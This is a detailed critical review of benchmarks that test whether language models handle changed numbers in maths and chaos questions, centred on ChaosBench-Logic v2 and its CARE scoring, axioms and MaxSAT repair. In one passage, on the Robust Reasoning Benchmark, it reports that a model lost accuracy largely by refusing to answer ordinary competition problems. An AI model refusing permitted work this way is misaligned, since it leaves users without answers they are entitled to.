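A model may ignore the value of r and answer from the general reputation of the logistic map. One test is to set r far below any plausible threshold, such as r = 0.5, where the population dies out. A model that answers TRUE there is not using r. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) has a similar test, NumEdit, for questions with numerical answers. It slightly changes exactly one number in a problem that the model has already solved, and a model that relies on memory may repeat the old answer.

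A model may use the value of r but not know the threshold. It will then be right when r is far from 3.57 and wrong when r is near it, like the responder that puts the start of chaos at 3.8 and fails at r = 3.7. An evaluator can confirm that the model was missing this fact by stating the correct threshold in the question and checking whether the model then gets r = 3.7 right.

A model may apply one threshold where there are several. It will then be right at 3.5 and 3.7 but wrong at 3.83. A single threshold also gives the wrong answer at 3.835 and 3.84, which are in the same window, so asking about those values too rules out an isolated slip.

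Finally, a model may choose a sound method and **miscalculate**. For example, at r = 3.7, starting from x = 0.5, the map returns to 0.519 after seven steps. A model that rounds too much could mistake this for a repeating cycle and answer FALSE. Such errors don't follow a threshold. To test for them, the evaluator can ask for the next value of x, or supply the value of λ and ask whether the map is chaotic. A model that fails only when it has to work out λ itself has a problem with calculation.

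### New numbers in school maths problems

Most tests that vary a number use problems where one formula works for every value. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one, a cook peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches of 30, which take 10 minutes each. Preparing 90 shrimps takes 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. With batches of 45, it takes 90/6 + (90/45) × 10 = 35 minutes. The same method gives both answers, so a model doesn't need to know about thresholds.

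Mirzadeh and colleagues filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models, which reasoned in writing before answering. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and most models did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new ones. The researchers suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, and that models imitate reasoning steps from training instead of reasoning logically. However, GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from the original problems to the new ones was negligible even in 2024.

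They also treat the variation between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B, for example, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If a model had a fixed 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would differ by about 18 points on average.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open-weight models with a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. The change in accuracy was significant for only eight. They found that the new problems tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant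 for four of the eight.

These results weaken the claim that models in general fail when numbers change, but the other 12 models may still have been affected. With only 100 original problems, a drop of a few points could easily have gone undetected. The causes also differed between models. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, did significantly worse on the new problems when it solved them in words, but not when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that its difficulty was with arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

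Random variations can also miss the numbers that a model handles worst. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for them deliberately. They repeatedly changed a problem's names and numbers to make a model's solution differ more from its correct solutions to other versions of the problem, treating a large difference as a sign of difficulty. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much as with random variations. All seven models dated from 2024 and reasoned in writing. This kind of search shows how badly a model can do, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet such failures.

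### When a new condition requires a new method

The rule "chaotic above 3.57" fails at 3.83, even though the question looks the same. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Perturb* around this kind of change. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had mathematically trained PhD students edit each in two ways. Both edits were small and changed the answer, but only the "hard" edit made the original method unusable.

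One of the original problems seats ten people around a table, chooses three at random, and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices, and 20 of them qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, and about a third of its mistakes came from solving the original problem instead.

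The table shows three models' accuracy when they reasoned in writing without tools.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

The two reasoning models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had little trouble with the simple edits. Their drop on the hard edits could be due to memorization or to the edited problems being more difficult. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems where it had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% to memorization, such as using the old method without checking that it still applied. With only 20 errors, the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 65%.

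The models were not allowed to run code, because a program that tries every possibility can easily solve many of the problems. In the seating problem, for example, a program could list all 720 orders and count the 20 that qualify. The results therefore describe models that had to find a suitable method themselves, and a model with a code tool could avoid many of these failures.

### The number of Alice's sisters

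In a much easier problem, changing a number can affect whether a model finds the right method at all. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They created four versions by changing N and M, with no number above 7, and asked each at least 30 times.

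The 2023 model GPT-4 was almost always right on one version of the question and almost always wrong on another. Letting it reason in writing did not remove the difference. With 60 attempts at each version, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The average accuracy, about 48%, does not show it.

Control questions ruled out some simple explanations. Models did well on every version when asked how many girls there are in total, which also has the answer M + 1. So they could read the numbers, work out that Alice is a girl and add one. The problem also doesn't require knowing a threshold, and a model that ignored the numbers could not be almost always right on one version. None of the four causes fits these results well. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognize the same problem in all its versions.

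Reasoning models did better, but not all were reliable. On a variant about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, averaged 59%, and its results still varied greatly with the numbers in the problem. Results for o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly, and both models averaged above 70% across three variants. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that closed models may have seen similar problems in training. They showed how this could happen by training Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem. Its accuracy rose from nearly zero to nearly 100% on most versions, but it still did poorly on a closely related problem that mentioned both Alice and her brother Bob.

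The test's main limitation is that it uses only a few versions of a few problems. It shows that a model can be unreliable on an easy question, but not how common such questions are.

### Gain and phase in MathBode

Instead of comparing a few values, Wang (2025), in *MathBode*, moves a parameter up and down in a wave and checks whether the model's answers follow. The parameter p takes 64 values in order:

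p_t = p₀ + ε · sin(2πft/64 + φ₀)

Here p₀ is the middle value, ε is the size of the swing and φ₀ sets the starting point. The frequency f is the number of complete waves in the 64 steps, which can be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Wang then fits a wave of the same frequency, a·sin(2πft/64) + b·cos(2πft/64) + c, to the model's answers and another to the correct ones. The height of each wave is √(a² + b²), and its phase, or timing, is the angle atan2(b, a). Two measures compare the waves:

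gain = height of the model's wave / height of the correct wave

phase error = phase of the model's wave − phase of the correct wave

A perfect model has a gain of 1 and a phase error of 0. A model that ignores the parameter has a gain of 0, because its answers don't change. Wang tested five models from 2023 to 2025 on five types of problem and asked for the answer as a single line containing a number. For most models, the gain fell at higher frequencies on linear equations and compound interest. Wang calls this "low-pass" behaviour, an engineering term for a system that follows slow changes but not fast ones. The phase error typically grew with frequency, which Wang describes as delayed tracking.

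A delay requires some memory of earlier steps, and it is unclear where that memory would come from. The dataset stores each step as a complete question with its own value of p. If the model answers each question separately and always gives the same answer to the same question, its answer depends only on the current p, not on how quickly p is changing.

Frequency still affects the results because it determines which values are tested. With φ₀ = 0, one wave in 64 steps uses 33 different values of p. Sixteen waves use only three: p₀ − ε, p₀ and p₀ + ε. Suppose a model has to multiply a length by p and is always right, except that at the two extreme values it answers as if p were p₀. It makes the same mistakes at every frequency, but the extremes account for 2 of the 64 questions at f = 1 and 32 of them at f = 16. Its gain works out as 1 − f/16:

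| Frequency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

This looks like a model that cannot keep up with fast changes, although it has no memory at all.

The phase error has a similar problem. When φ₀ = 0, the wave passes through the same values of p rising and falling, and a model without memory gives the same answers both times. The cosine terms then cancel, so b is 0 and the phase error can only be 0° or, if the answers move in the wrong direction, 180°. Wang also used starting points of 120° and 240°, where the rising and falling values don't match exactly, so erratic answers can produce other phase errors. Small differences between repeated runs could do the same. DeepSeek V3.1's average phase error of 26° on pairs of linear equations is therefore evidence of inaccurate or inconsistent answers, but not of delay.

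The gain is still useful for telling causes apart. The table shows how far it was from 1 on average at frequencies of 4 and 8.

| Type of problem | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar triangles | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
| One linear equation | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.313 |
| Ratio p/(p + k) | 0.002 | 0.010 | 5.059 |
| Pair of linear equations | 0.188 | 0.308 | 0.622 |
| Compound interest | 0.051 | 6.819 | 8.418 |

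A model that ignored p would score exactly 1 in every row. GPT-4o's 6.819 on compound interest means that, on average, its answers moved nearly eight times as much as they should have, so it was using p but miscalculating. The gain does not detect every error. It is still 1 if every answer is too high by the same amount, so evaluators also need to report accuracy.

Wang also combines gain and phase error into an overall score, where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.834, GPT-4o 0.778 and Mixtral 8×7B 0.360. These scores can help rank the models by accuracy on such problems, but they don't measure how quickly a model responds to change.

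### What reasoning and code change

A model that can reason before answering doesn't need to remember where the logistic map becomes chaotic. At r = 3.83, starting from x = 0.5, the next four values are 0.9575, 0.1559, 0.5039 and 0.9574, so the cycle of three is already visible. A model that can run code avoids most arithmetic errors and can calculate λ over thousands of steps, which also works for values of r where a few steps by hand would mislead. Computing the answer doesn't help if the model fails to notice that r matters or writes the wrong program.

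Even a correct formula can fail for some starting values. At r = 4, a program that starts from x = 0.5 gets a slope of 0 there, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. The model has to detect this problem and choose another starting point.

Capable models now have little trouble with school maths problems when the numbers are changed. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. The model solved them by reasoning in writing, writing one program, or writing and running code step by step.

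| Method | Original | Changed | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in writing | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Accuracy fell by less than two points with every method, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Writing code helped little because the model could already do the arithmetic. Code helped earlier models more. Kutakh cites a 2023 study in which replacing the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones cut accuracy by about 70% for models that reasoned in words, but by 14.3% for models that wrote code.

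The remaining errors often came from misreading the problem. One problem asks how long someone spends writing letters to pen pals each week, and the correct answer is three hours. Working step by step in code, Haiku answered six hours all eight times it was given the original version, apparently because it counted the letters received as well as those sent. In another, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The total is 200 items if this refers to the 60 cannoli he has just bought and 240 if it refers to the 100 he now has, and doing the calculation in code does not settle which is meant.

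In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested three recent commercial models on a task where the parameter is a program's input. The models had to predict the output of 684 short programs, first for the original input from a public benchmark and then for ten new inputs.

| Model | Original input | New inputs | Programs with every input right |
|---|---|---|---|
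| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |

New inputs made almost no difference to the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 Nano, but GPT-5.2 lost nearly 20 points. Its accuracy fell just as far, to about 76%, when Spiess and colleagues kept the input and only renamed the variables, which cannot change the output. The drop is therefore less likely to mean that GPT-5.2 ignores the input than that it was unusually good at the original benchmark, perhaps because it had seen those programs in training. All three models ran at default settings, so GPT-5.2 may also have reasoned less than the others.

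All three had more trouble when a new input made the program crash. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the error in 48.6% of these cases, GPT-5 Nano in 72.0% and GPT-5.2 in 14.8%. As in a periodic window of the logistic map, changing the number changes the kind of result. Some of these failures may be due to the prompt, which asked for an output value and could have encouraged the models to invent one. A model allowed to run the program would get the error as output.

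Researchers can still find changes to problems that lower the strongest models' accuracy. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) created variants of olympiad-style maths problems, including some with missing information and no solution, and published examples where frontier models' accuracy dropped. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such failures occur. A drop may also have nothing to do with reasoning. When *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition problems, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, largely because it refused to answer.

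Capable models therefore mostly no longer fail when a question puts a new number into a familiar formula and they have room to work out the answer. Some models still fail when they must answer immediately, and errors also remain when a model misreads the problem or keeps using the same method after a new number makes a different one necessary. None of these studies tested a current model that could run code on threshold questions like those about the logistic map. The near-chance results that Thomas reports on such questions come mostly from models that answered directly.

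## Three failures measured together: ChaosBench-Logic v2

Thomas designed ChaosBench-Logic v2 to test for all three failures. Its 40,886 questions are about 165 dynamical systems, 30 chosen by hand and 135 from dysts, a software library of such systems.

Each system has a list of 27 properties, called predicates, marked TRUE or FALSE. Examples are chaotic, periodic, random and bounded (never leaving a finite region). Seventy-eight axioms connect the properties. Of these, 31 are implications, such as "a chaotic system is deterministic", and 47 are exclusions, such as "a chaotic system is not periodic". Thomas generated the answer key from these lists and axioms.

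The questions fall into 11 families. The last column gives the mean MCC of the ten models that took the whole test.

| Family | Questions | What it tests | Mean MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended systems | 45 | Recalling a fact | 0.81 |
| Indicator diagnostic | 530 | Interpreting a numerical indicator of chaos | 0.59 |
| Logical inference | 1,758 | Drawing a conclusion from stated premises | 0.52 |
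| Multi-hop | 6,000 | Following a chain of two to six links | 0.48 |
| Adversarial (two families) | 978 | Resisting misleading cues and common misconceptions | 0.44–0.45 |
| Atomic | 25,307 | Whether a system has one property | 0.32 |
| Perturbation | 1,994 | Coping with small changes | 0.26 |
| Paraphrase | 4,139 | Coping with rewording | 0.25 |
| Cross-indicator | 67 | Combining several indicators | 0.18 |
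| Regime transition | 68 | Behaviour at a stated parameter value | 0.05 |

A typical atomic question is "Is Lorenz-63 chaotic?", about a simplified model of air circulation that is the best-known chaotic system. It gives no parameter value, and each system has only one label for each property. A model that answers from a system's reputation can therefore do well on this family, which makes up 62% of the test. Only the 68 regime-transition questions, such as "At α=15.6, is Chua's circuit chaotic?", were written to depend on a threshold. (Chua's circuit is a simple electronic circuit that can behave chaotically.)

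The prompt included no solved examples, and the 16-token limit made most models answer directly. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,024 tokens, which left room for internal reasoning, but the paper doesn't report how much they did.

### The five diagnostics of CARE

Thomas proposes a scoring protocol called CARE, short for Calibration- and Adversarial-Robust Evaluation. It reports five things:

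- **MCC** over the whole test, as the main score.
- **Macro-family MCC**, the average of the MCCs for the separate families, so that the large atomic family doesn't hide failures elsewhere.
- **Calibration**, which compares the model's predicted TRUE rate with the base rate of 49.5%. A difference of more than 10 percentage points raises a flag for prior collapse.
- **Consistency**, the MCC on the paraphrase and perturbation families. A value below 0.30 raises a flag.
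- **Coverage**, the share of replies with no readable verdict. More than 0.5% raises a flag.

A fourth flag, for asymmetric recall, appears when TPR and TNR differ by more than 0.3. It adds nothing to the calibration flag on this test. When half the answers are TRUE, the predicted TRUE rate differs from 50% by half the gap between TPR and TNR, so a gap of 0.3 puts the predicted rate 15 points off, enough to raise the calibration flag.

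Macro-family MCC has a different weakness, because it gives every family the same weight. The three families with fewer than 100 questions make up 0.4% of the test but have 27% of the weight in the average, so a few lucky answers on them can noticeably change the score.

### Results for the ten models

| Model | Released | Token limit | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 16 | 0.797 | 0.601 |
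| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 1,024 | 0.747 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2024 | 16 | 0.738 | 0.478 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | not stated | 16 | 0.724 | 0.469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 1,024 | 0.718 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 16 | 0.721 | 0.450 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 2024 | 16 | 0.711 | 0.426 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 2024 | 16 | 0.681 | 0.373 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 2024 | 16 | 0.599 | 0.240 |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 16 | 0.613 | 0.228 |

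Four other models took only part of the test. One of them, o3-mini, scored 0.608 on 5,000 questions, slightly above Sonnet's score on the full set. The difference is too small to rank them, so o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, did about as well as Sonnet, a 2026 model that answered directly.

Using MCC instead of balanced accuracy changes the ranking very little. Besides the swap between LLaMA 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already described, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o change places. Ordinary accuracy would also give nearly the same order because the test is almost balanced. CARE is more informative when it breaks down results by answer or by family.

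Thomas shows the flags for four models. LLaMA 3.1-8B, the earlier example of a strong lean towards FALSE, gets flags for prior collapse, asymmetric recall and inconsistency. Mistral-7B gets flags for coverage and inconsistency, and Qwen 2.5-32B gets one for inconsistency. Sonnet gets none. It leans towards FALSE, with a TPR of 0.72 and a TNR of 0.87, but its predicted TRUE rate of 42.5% is within the permitted 10 points.

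### A boundary between rules and numerical facts?

Models had a mean MCC of 0.52 on logical inference but 0.05 on regime transition, and the paper's central claim is about this gap. According to Thomas, models can apply rules when a question states the premises, but they cannot supply numerical premises, such as the point at which the logistic map becomes chaotic. Thomas calls this "a precise boundary" between what models can learn from text and what requires "numerical grounding".

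Results on two other question families do not fit this account. Indicator questions give a model a number and ask what it means. The 0–1 test, one such indicator, gives a value near 0 for regular motion and near 1 for chaos. Unless the question explains this, the model has to supply that numerical fact. Yet the mean MCC on indicator questions was 0.59, higher than on logical inference, and Qwen 2.5-32B reached 0.91. The mean on cross-indicator questions was only 0.18. The difficulty may therefore lie in combining several pieces of evidence, or in remembering facts about particular systems, rather than in numerical facts themselves.

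The logical-inference questions do not always include all the information needed to answer them either. One example, in shortened form, is "Given Torus is stat. predictable, must it be bounded?" It includes a premise but not the rule connecting statistical predictability with boundedness. If the full question also omits the rule, the model must supply it.

It is also unclear why a model could not learn these thresholds from text. Textbooks print the value 3.57 for the logistic map, so a model may have read it and still fail to retrieve or apply it in a one-word answer.

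Thomas's argument that larger models don't solve the problem relies on too few models to establish a trend. It is based on Qwen 2.5, whose results on regime transition stayed near chance from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. But the 7B model answered only 1,000 questions, and about two of those were on regime transition if the sample had the same mix of families as the full test. That leaves only the 14B and 32B models to compare.

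### Regime transition is not near-random for every model

The abstract says that reasoning about regime transitions "remains near-random (MCC = 0.05) even for frontier models". That figure is an average over ten models, and the appendix shows that the strongest did much better. The table gives the two complete confusion matrices from the appendix and, for each, the probability that a model with no skill would get an MCC at least as far from zero.

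| Model | TP | FP | TN | FN | MCC | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 5 | 32 | 16 | 0.38 | 0.2% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 9 | 17 | 20 | 22 | −0.17 | 15% |

Sonnet answered 47 of the 68 questions correctly, or 69%. A model that always answered FALSE would have got 37 right, or 54%. The probabilities come from the chi-square test described earlier, which for Sonnet gives 68 × 0.38², or about 9.9, above the threshold of 3.84.

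Sonnet was the best of ten models, so its high score could be partly luck. Multiplying the 0.2% by ten, a standard and cautious correction, gives about 2%, so luck is still an unlikely explanation. The questions may also be less independent than the test assumes, since several could be about the same system. But an MCC of 0.38 would be significant even with only 27 independent questions.

Sonnet's result is still imprecise: its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.57, so its true ability could be weak or fairly good. Most of its errors were on TRUE questions, where it was right 15 times out of 31. It answered TRUE to 29% of the questions, although TRUE was correct for 46%. On this family alone, it would get the flags for prior collapse and asymmetric recall that it avoids on the full test.

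For LLaMA 3.3-70B, Thomas makes the opposite claim, that misleading rules of thumb caused "systematic anti-correlation". The model's MCC was below zero, which means it was wrong more often than guessing would predict. Thomas says the confusion matrix confirms this, but MCC is calculated from the same four counts, so the matrix is not additional evidence.

LLaMA's MCC of −0.17 on 68 questions is well within the range of chance. If ten models all guessed independently, the lowest score would be at least this bad more than half the time. Mistral-7B's −0.10 is even weaker evidence, because a guessing model would score at least that far from zero about 40% of the time. If all ten models had been guessing, about five would have had negative scores, but only two did. LLaMA may have a misleading rule of thumb, but reliably detecting an MCC of −0.17 would take about 260 questions.

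The published results also limit what the other models can have scored. Sonnet led Qwen 2.5-32B by 0.19 on this family, so Qwen's MCC was also about 0.19. Given Sonnet's and Qwen's scores and the two negative ones, the remaining six scores must total about 0.2 for the mean to be 0.05. None of the six was negative, so none can have been much above 0.2. The six models include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two with room to reason.

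Those two results are the paper's best evidence that the questions are hard even for models that can reason. But the evidence is weak, because 1,024 tokens leave little room for iterating a map or integrating an equation, and the models may have used fewer.

Some questions may also be faulty. Whether Chua's circuit is chaotic at α = 15.6 depends on its other constants, which the shortened question in the paper leaves out. If the answer key used a single threshold for the logistic map, it would be wrong inside the periodic windows, and a model that calculated the behaviour correctly there would lose marks.

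### The consistency score does not compare answers

CARE's consistency score is the MCC on reworded or altered questions. It measures correctness, because evaluators compare each answer only with the answer key, not with the model's answer to another wording.

Suppose a benchmark asks about each fact in several wordings, and the correct answer is TRUE for half of the facts and FALSE for the rest. One model gives the same answer to every wording of a fact and is right about 62.5% of the TRUE facts and 62.5% of the FALSE ones. Another is right on 62.5% of the wordings of every fact. Both have an MCC of 0.25, the mean that Thomas reports for paraphrases, but two answers about the same fact always agree for the first model and agree only about 53% of the time for the second. CARE would flag both models as inconsistent, along with a model that gives the same answer to every question.

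Thomas interprets the low scores as evidence of "fragile retrieval", meaning that models know a fact when the question is simple but change their answer when the wording changes. Thomas bases this on a comparison with atomic questions, where the mean MCC was 0.32, only 0.07 higher than on paraphrases. But an MCC of 0.32 is too low to show that models know the facts even when the question is simple.

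A difference of that size can arise even if wording has no effect. A model that correctly answers 66% of TRUE questions and 66% of FALSE questions has an MCC of 0.32 when the two are equally common, but 0.26 when 20% of the answers are TRUE. The paper gives the share of TRUE answers for the whole test but not for the paraphrase family. The two families may also cover different systems and properties, some harder than others.

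The paper lists the perturbation family as a test of robustness to changes in parameters, but CARE treats it as a test of "surface-level variation". A change in a parameter can alter the correct answer, so averaging the two kinds of question would be a reasonable measure of correctness but a poor measure of consistency.

The benchmark could support a proper comparison. With 165 systems and 27 properties, there are at most 4,455 facts about whether a given system has a given property. The atomic family has 25,307 questions, so there must be nearly six questions per fact on average. Anyone with the models' individual answers could group them by fact and count how often each model's answers agree. The same grouping would show how many independent facts the test contains, which affects its margins of error.

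### Are the axioms true?

Thomas confirmed that all the systems' labels satisfy the axioms. But if an axiom is false, this check can force a label in the answer key to be wrong, and several of the axioms are doubtful.

The first is that every chaotic system is mixing. The ontology file published with the dataset, which defines the ChaosBench-Logic properties, says that a system is mixing if its correlations decay to zero. In other words, knowing its state now eventually tells an observer nothing about its state later. The logistic map at r = 3.6 is a counterexample. It has a positive Lyapunov exponent of about 0.18 and never settles into a cycle. Starting from x = 0.5, its next eight values are:

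0.900, 0.324, 0.788, 0.600, 0.864, 0.424, 0.879, 0.383

The values always alternate between a high band, from about 0.788 to 0.900, and a low band, from about 0.324 to 0.600, though their positions within each band are chaotic. If the population is in the high band now, it will be there again after exactly a million steps. The correlation therefore doesn't decay, and the map is chaotic but not mixing. This is called banded chaos, and it occurs wherever the logistic map is chaotic for parameter values between about 3.57 and 3.68.

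Some definitions of chaos require a form of mixing, but the one in the ontology file does not. The paper includes mixing in its list of what chaos implies, but the file leaves it out. The correct answer to a question such as "Must a chaotic system be mixing?" is therefore TRUE under the paper's list but not under the file's.

Under another rule, a conservative system, meaning one that preserves volume in its space of possible states, is bounded and ergodic. A system is ergodic if its average behaviour over a long time equals the average over all its possible states. Two frictionless pendulums that do not interact are conservative but not ergodic. Each keeps its starting energy, so if only one is swinging at the start, the other never moves, and the long-run average leaves out the states in which they share the energy. The rule is also wrong about boundedness, because a particle drifting through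 empty space at constant speed preserves volume but leaves every finite region.

The ontology file contains a conflict with this rule. It lists the undamped oscillator, a textbook conservative system, as periodic, and gives periodic orbits as examples of systems that are not ergodic. A single periodic orbit is ergodic under standard ergodic theory, so changing the example could resolve the conflict, but the pendulums would still contradict the rule.

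A related problem is that the paper's axioms imply that every hyperchaotic system is dissipative, meaning that it shrinks volumes. Hyperchaos usually means having at least two positive Lyapunov exponents. The Arnold cat map, which the ontology file uses as an example of chaos, stretches and folds a square while preserving its area. Two cat maps running side by side have two positive exponents and still preserve volume, so they are hyperchaotic but not dissipative.

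The first version of the benchmark, *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026), also had a questionable rule that every system with a strange attractor is chaotic. An attractor is a set of states towards which a system settles, and a strange one is defined in the ontology file as having a fractal structure. In 1984, Grebogi and colleagues described attractors that are strange in this geometric sense but have no positive Lyapunov exponent, so they are not chaotic. Some textbooks instead define strange attractors by their sensitivity to starting points, which would make the rule true by definition. Version 2's published axioms do not include the rule, but its ontology file still treats a strange attractor as sufficient for chaos.

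Individual labels can be doubtful too. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process describes a quantity that fluctuates randomly but is pulled back towards an average. The ChaosBench-Logic file labels it as not statistically predictable, but its long-run mean and variance have simple formulas, which meets the file's own definition of statistically predictable. The process is also ergodic but has no upper or lower limit, which contradicts the paper's axiom that ergodic systems are bounded.

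These errors affect some questions more than others. In the paper's main multi-hop example, the question states the whole chain of rules, so a model can reach the expected answer even if one of the rules is false in general. The risk is greater when a model has to supply the rule itself, because a model that uses the correct rule will lose marks if the answer key relies on a false one. Someone would have to audit a sample of questions to find out how often this happens. Until then, small differences in score between strong models may partly reflect how closely they follow the benchmark's conventions.

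### Repairing answers with a MaxSAT solver

Thomas also used the axioms to correct the models' answers with a MaxSAT solver, a program that finds the assignment of TRUE and FALSE values that obeys certain fixed rules while satisfying as many other conditions as possible. The fixed rules were the 78 axioms, and the other conditions were a model's answers about a system. The solver changed as few answers as it could to remove every contradiction.

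The following invented example shows two sets of answers about Lorenz-63, which is chaotic, and what the solver would do with them.

| Property | Correct answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| Deterministic | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| Positive Lyapunov exponent | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
| Sensitive to starting point | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
| Random | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
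| Smallest repair | | Random becomes FALSE | Chaotic becomes FALSE |

The repair corrects the first model's only mistake. The second model made two mistakes, but the solver can remove the contradiction by changing just one correct answer to a wrong one. Repair therefore works best when most of a model's answers about a system are already right, and it can add errors when they are not.

On the atomic questions, repair helped two weak models. LLaMA 3.1-8B's MCC rose from 0.22 to 0.33 after the solver changed 11.2% of its answers, and Mistral-7B's rose from 0.17 to 0.28 after it changed 19.0%. Sonnet's MCC fell by 0.006.

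Part of the improvement may be due to the design of the test. The answer key obeys all 78 axioms, so making a model's answers obey the axioms tends to bring those answers closer to the key, even where an axiom is false. Some of the gain may also come from merging answers to different wordings. Repair produces one verdict for each property of a system, while the atomic family asks about the same property several times, so Thomas may have merged those answers first. A comparison with a simple majority vote over the wordings would separate the effect of merging from that of the axioms.

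When Thomas used the repaired properties to answer logical-inference and multi-hop questions, the scores fell. LLaMA's MCC on multi-hop questions dropped by 0.20. The paper concludes that constraints can fix contradictions but not errors of reasoning. The drop may have a simpler explanation. A multi-hop question often states relevant facts, which a model can use when it answers directly. Those facts are lost when its answer is replaced with one based on the properties it assigned to the system. Even after repair, those properties are inaccurate, with an MCC of 0.33 for LLaMA. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a solver would fail if it also received the premises in the question.

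### The chain-of-thought trial

The paper's only test of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, used LLaMA 3.1-8B on the 135 regime-transition and cross-indicator questions. Of the 67 cross-indicator replies, 57 had no readable verdict. Thomas reports that the MCC on regime transition "remained" at 0.0, but that figure is based on only two replies because the others had no readable verdict.

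The paper explains that the model wrote out its reasoning without ending in TRUE or FALSE. It does not give the token limit for this trial, and a limit that cut the replies short would have had the same effect. Either way, the trial shows only that this setup failed to produce answers, not whether reasoning helps a small model with these questions. Thomas acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

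### Zero per cent on the first version's compositional questions

The first version of the benchmark, from January 2026, had 621 questions about 30 systems. Thomas tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA-3 70B, and reports accuracies of 91% to 94% without chain-of-thought prompting. Two runs with chain-of-thought prompting scored 88.2% and 89.5%.

Every model scored exactly 0% on the compositional questions, which require combining several facts. Thomas takes this as evidence that models give good individual answers but cannot maintain a consistent picture of a system. But a model that guessed would get about half of these yes/no questions right, so a simple lack of ability would not produce a score of zero. Answers that are always wrong contain as much information about the correct answers as ones that are always right, because reversing them would give a score of 100%.

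How surprising the zeros are depends on the number of compositional questions, which the paper doesn't give. GPT-4 got about 37 of the 621 questions wrong, including all the compositional ones, so there were at most about 37 of those. If there were ten, a model guessing at random would get them all wrong about once in a thousand attempts, and four models guessing independently would all do so about once in a trillion.

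A fault in the answer key or the scoring program is a more likely explanation for the zeros than a misconception that all the models share and that affects every compositional question, because such a fault would affect every model in the same way. For example, if the key stored these answers in a form that the program did not expect, every reply would count as wrong. Comparing a few of the replies with the key would show which explanation is right. Thomas revised the paper in October 2026, and its abstract still reports the zeros.

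Version 2 also gives a reason to doubt them. The ten models had a mean MCC of 0.48 on its multi-hop questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.64. Models that couldn't combine facts at all would be unlikely to score this high, although the questions and most of the models differ from those in the first version.

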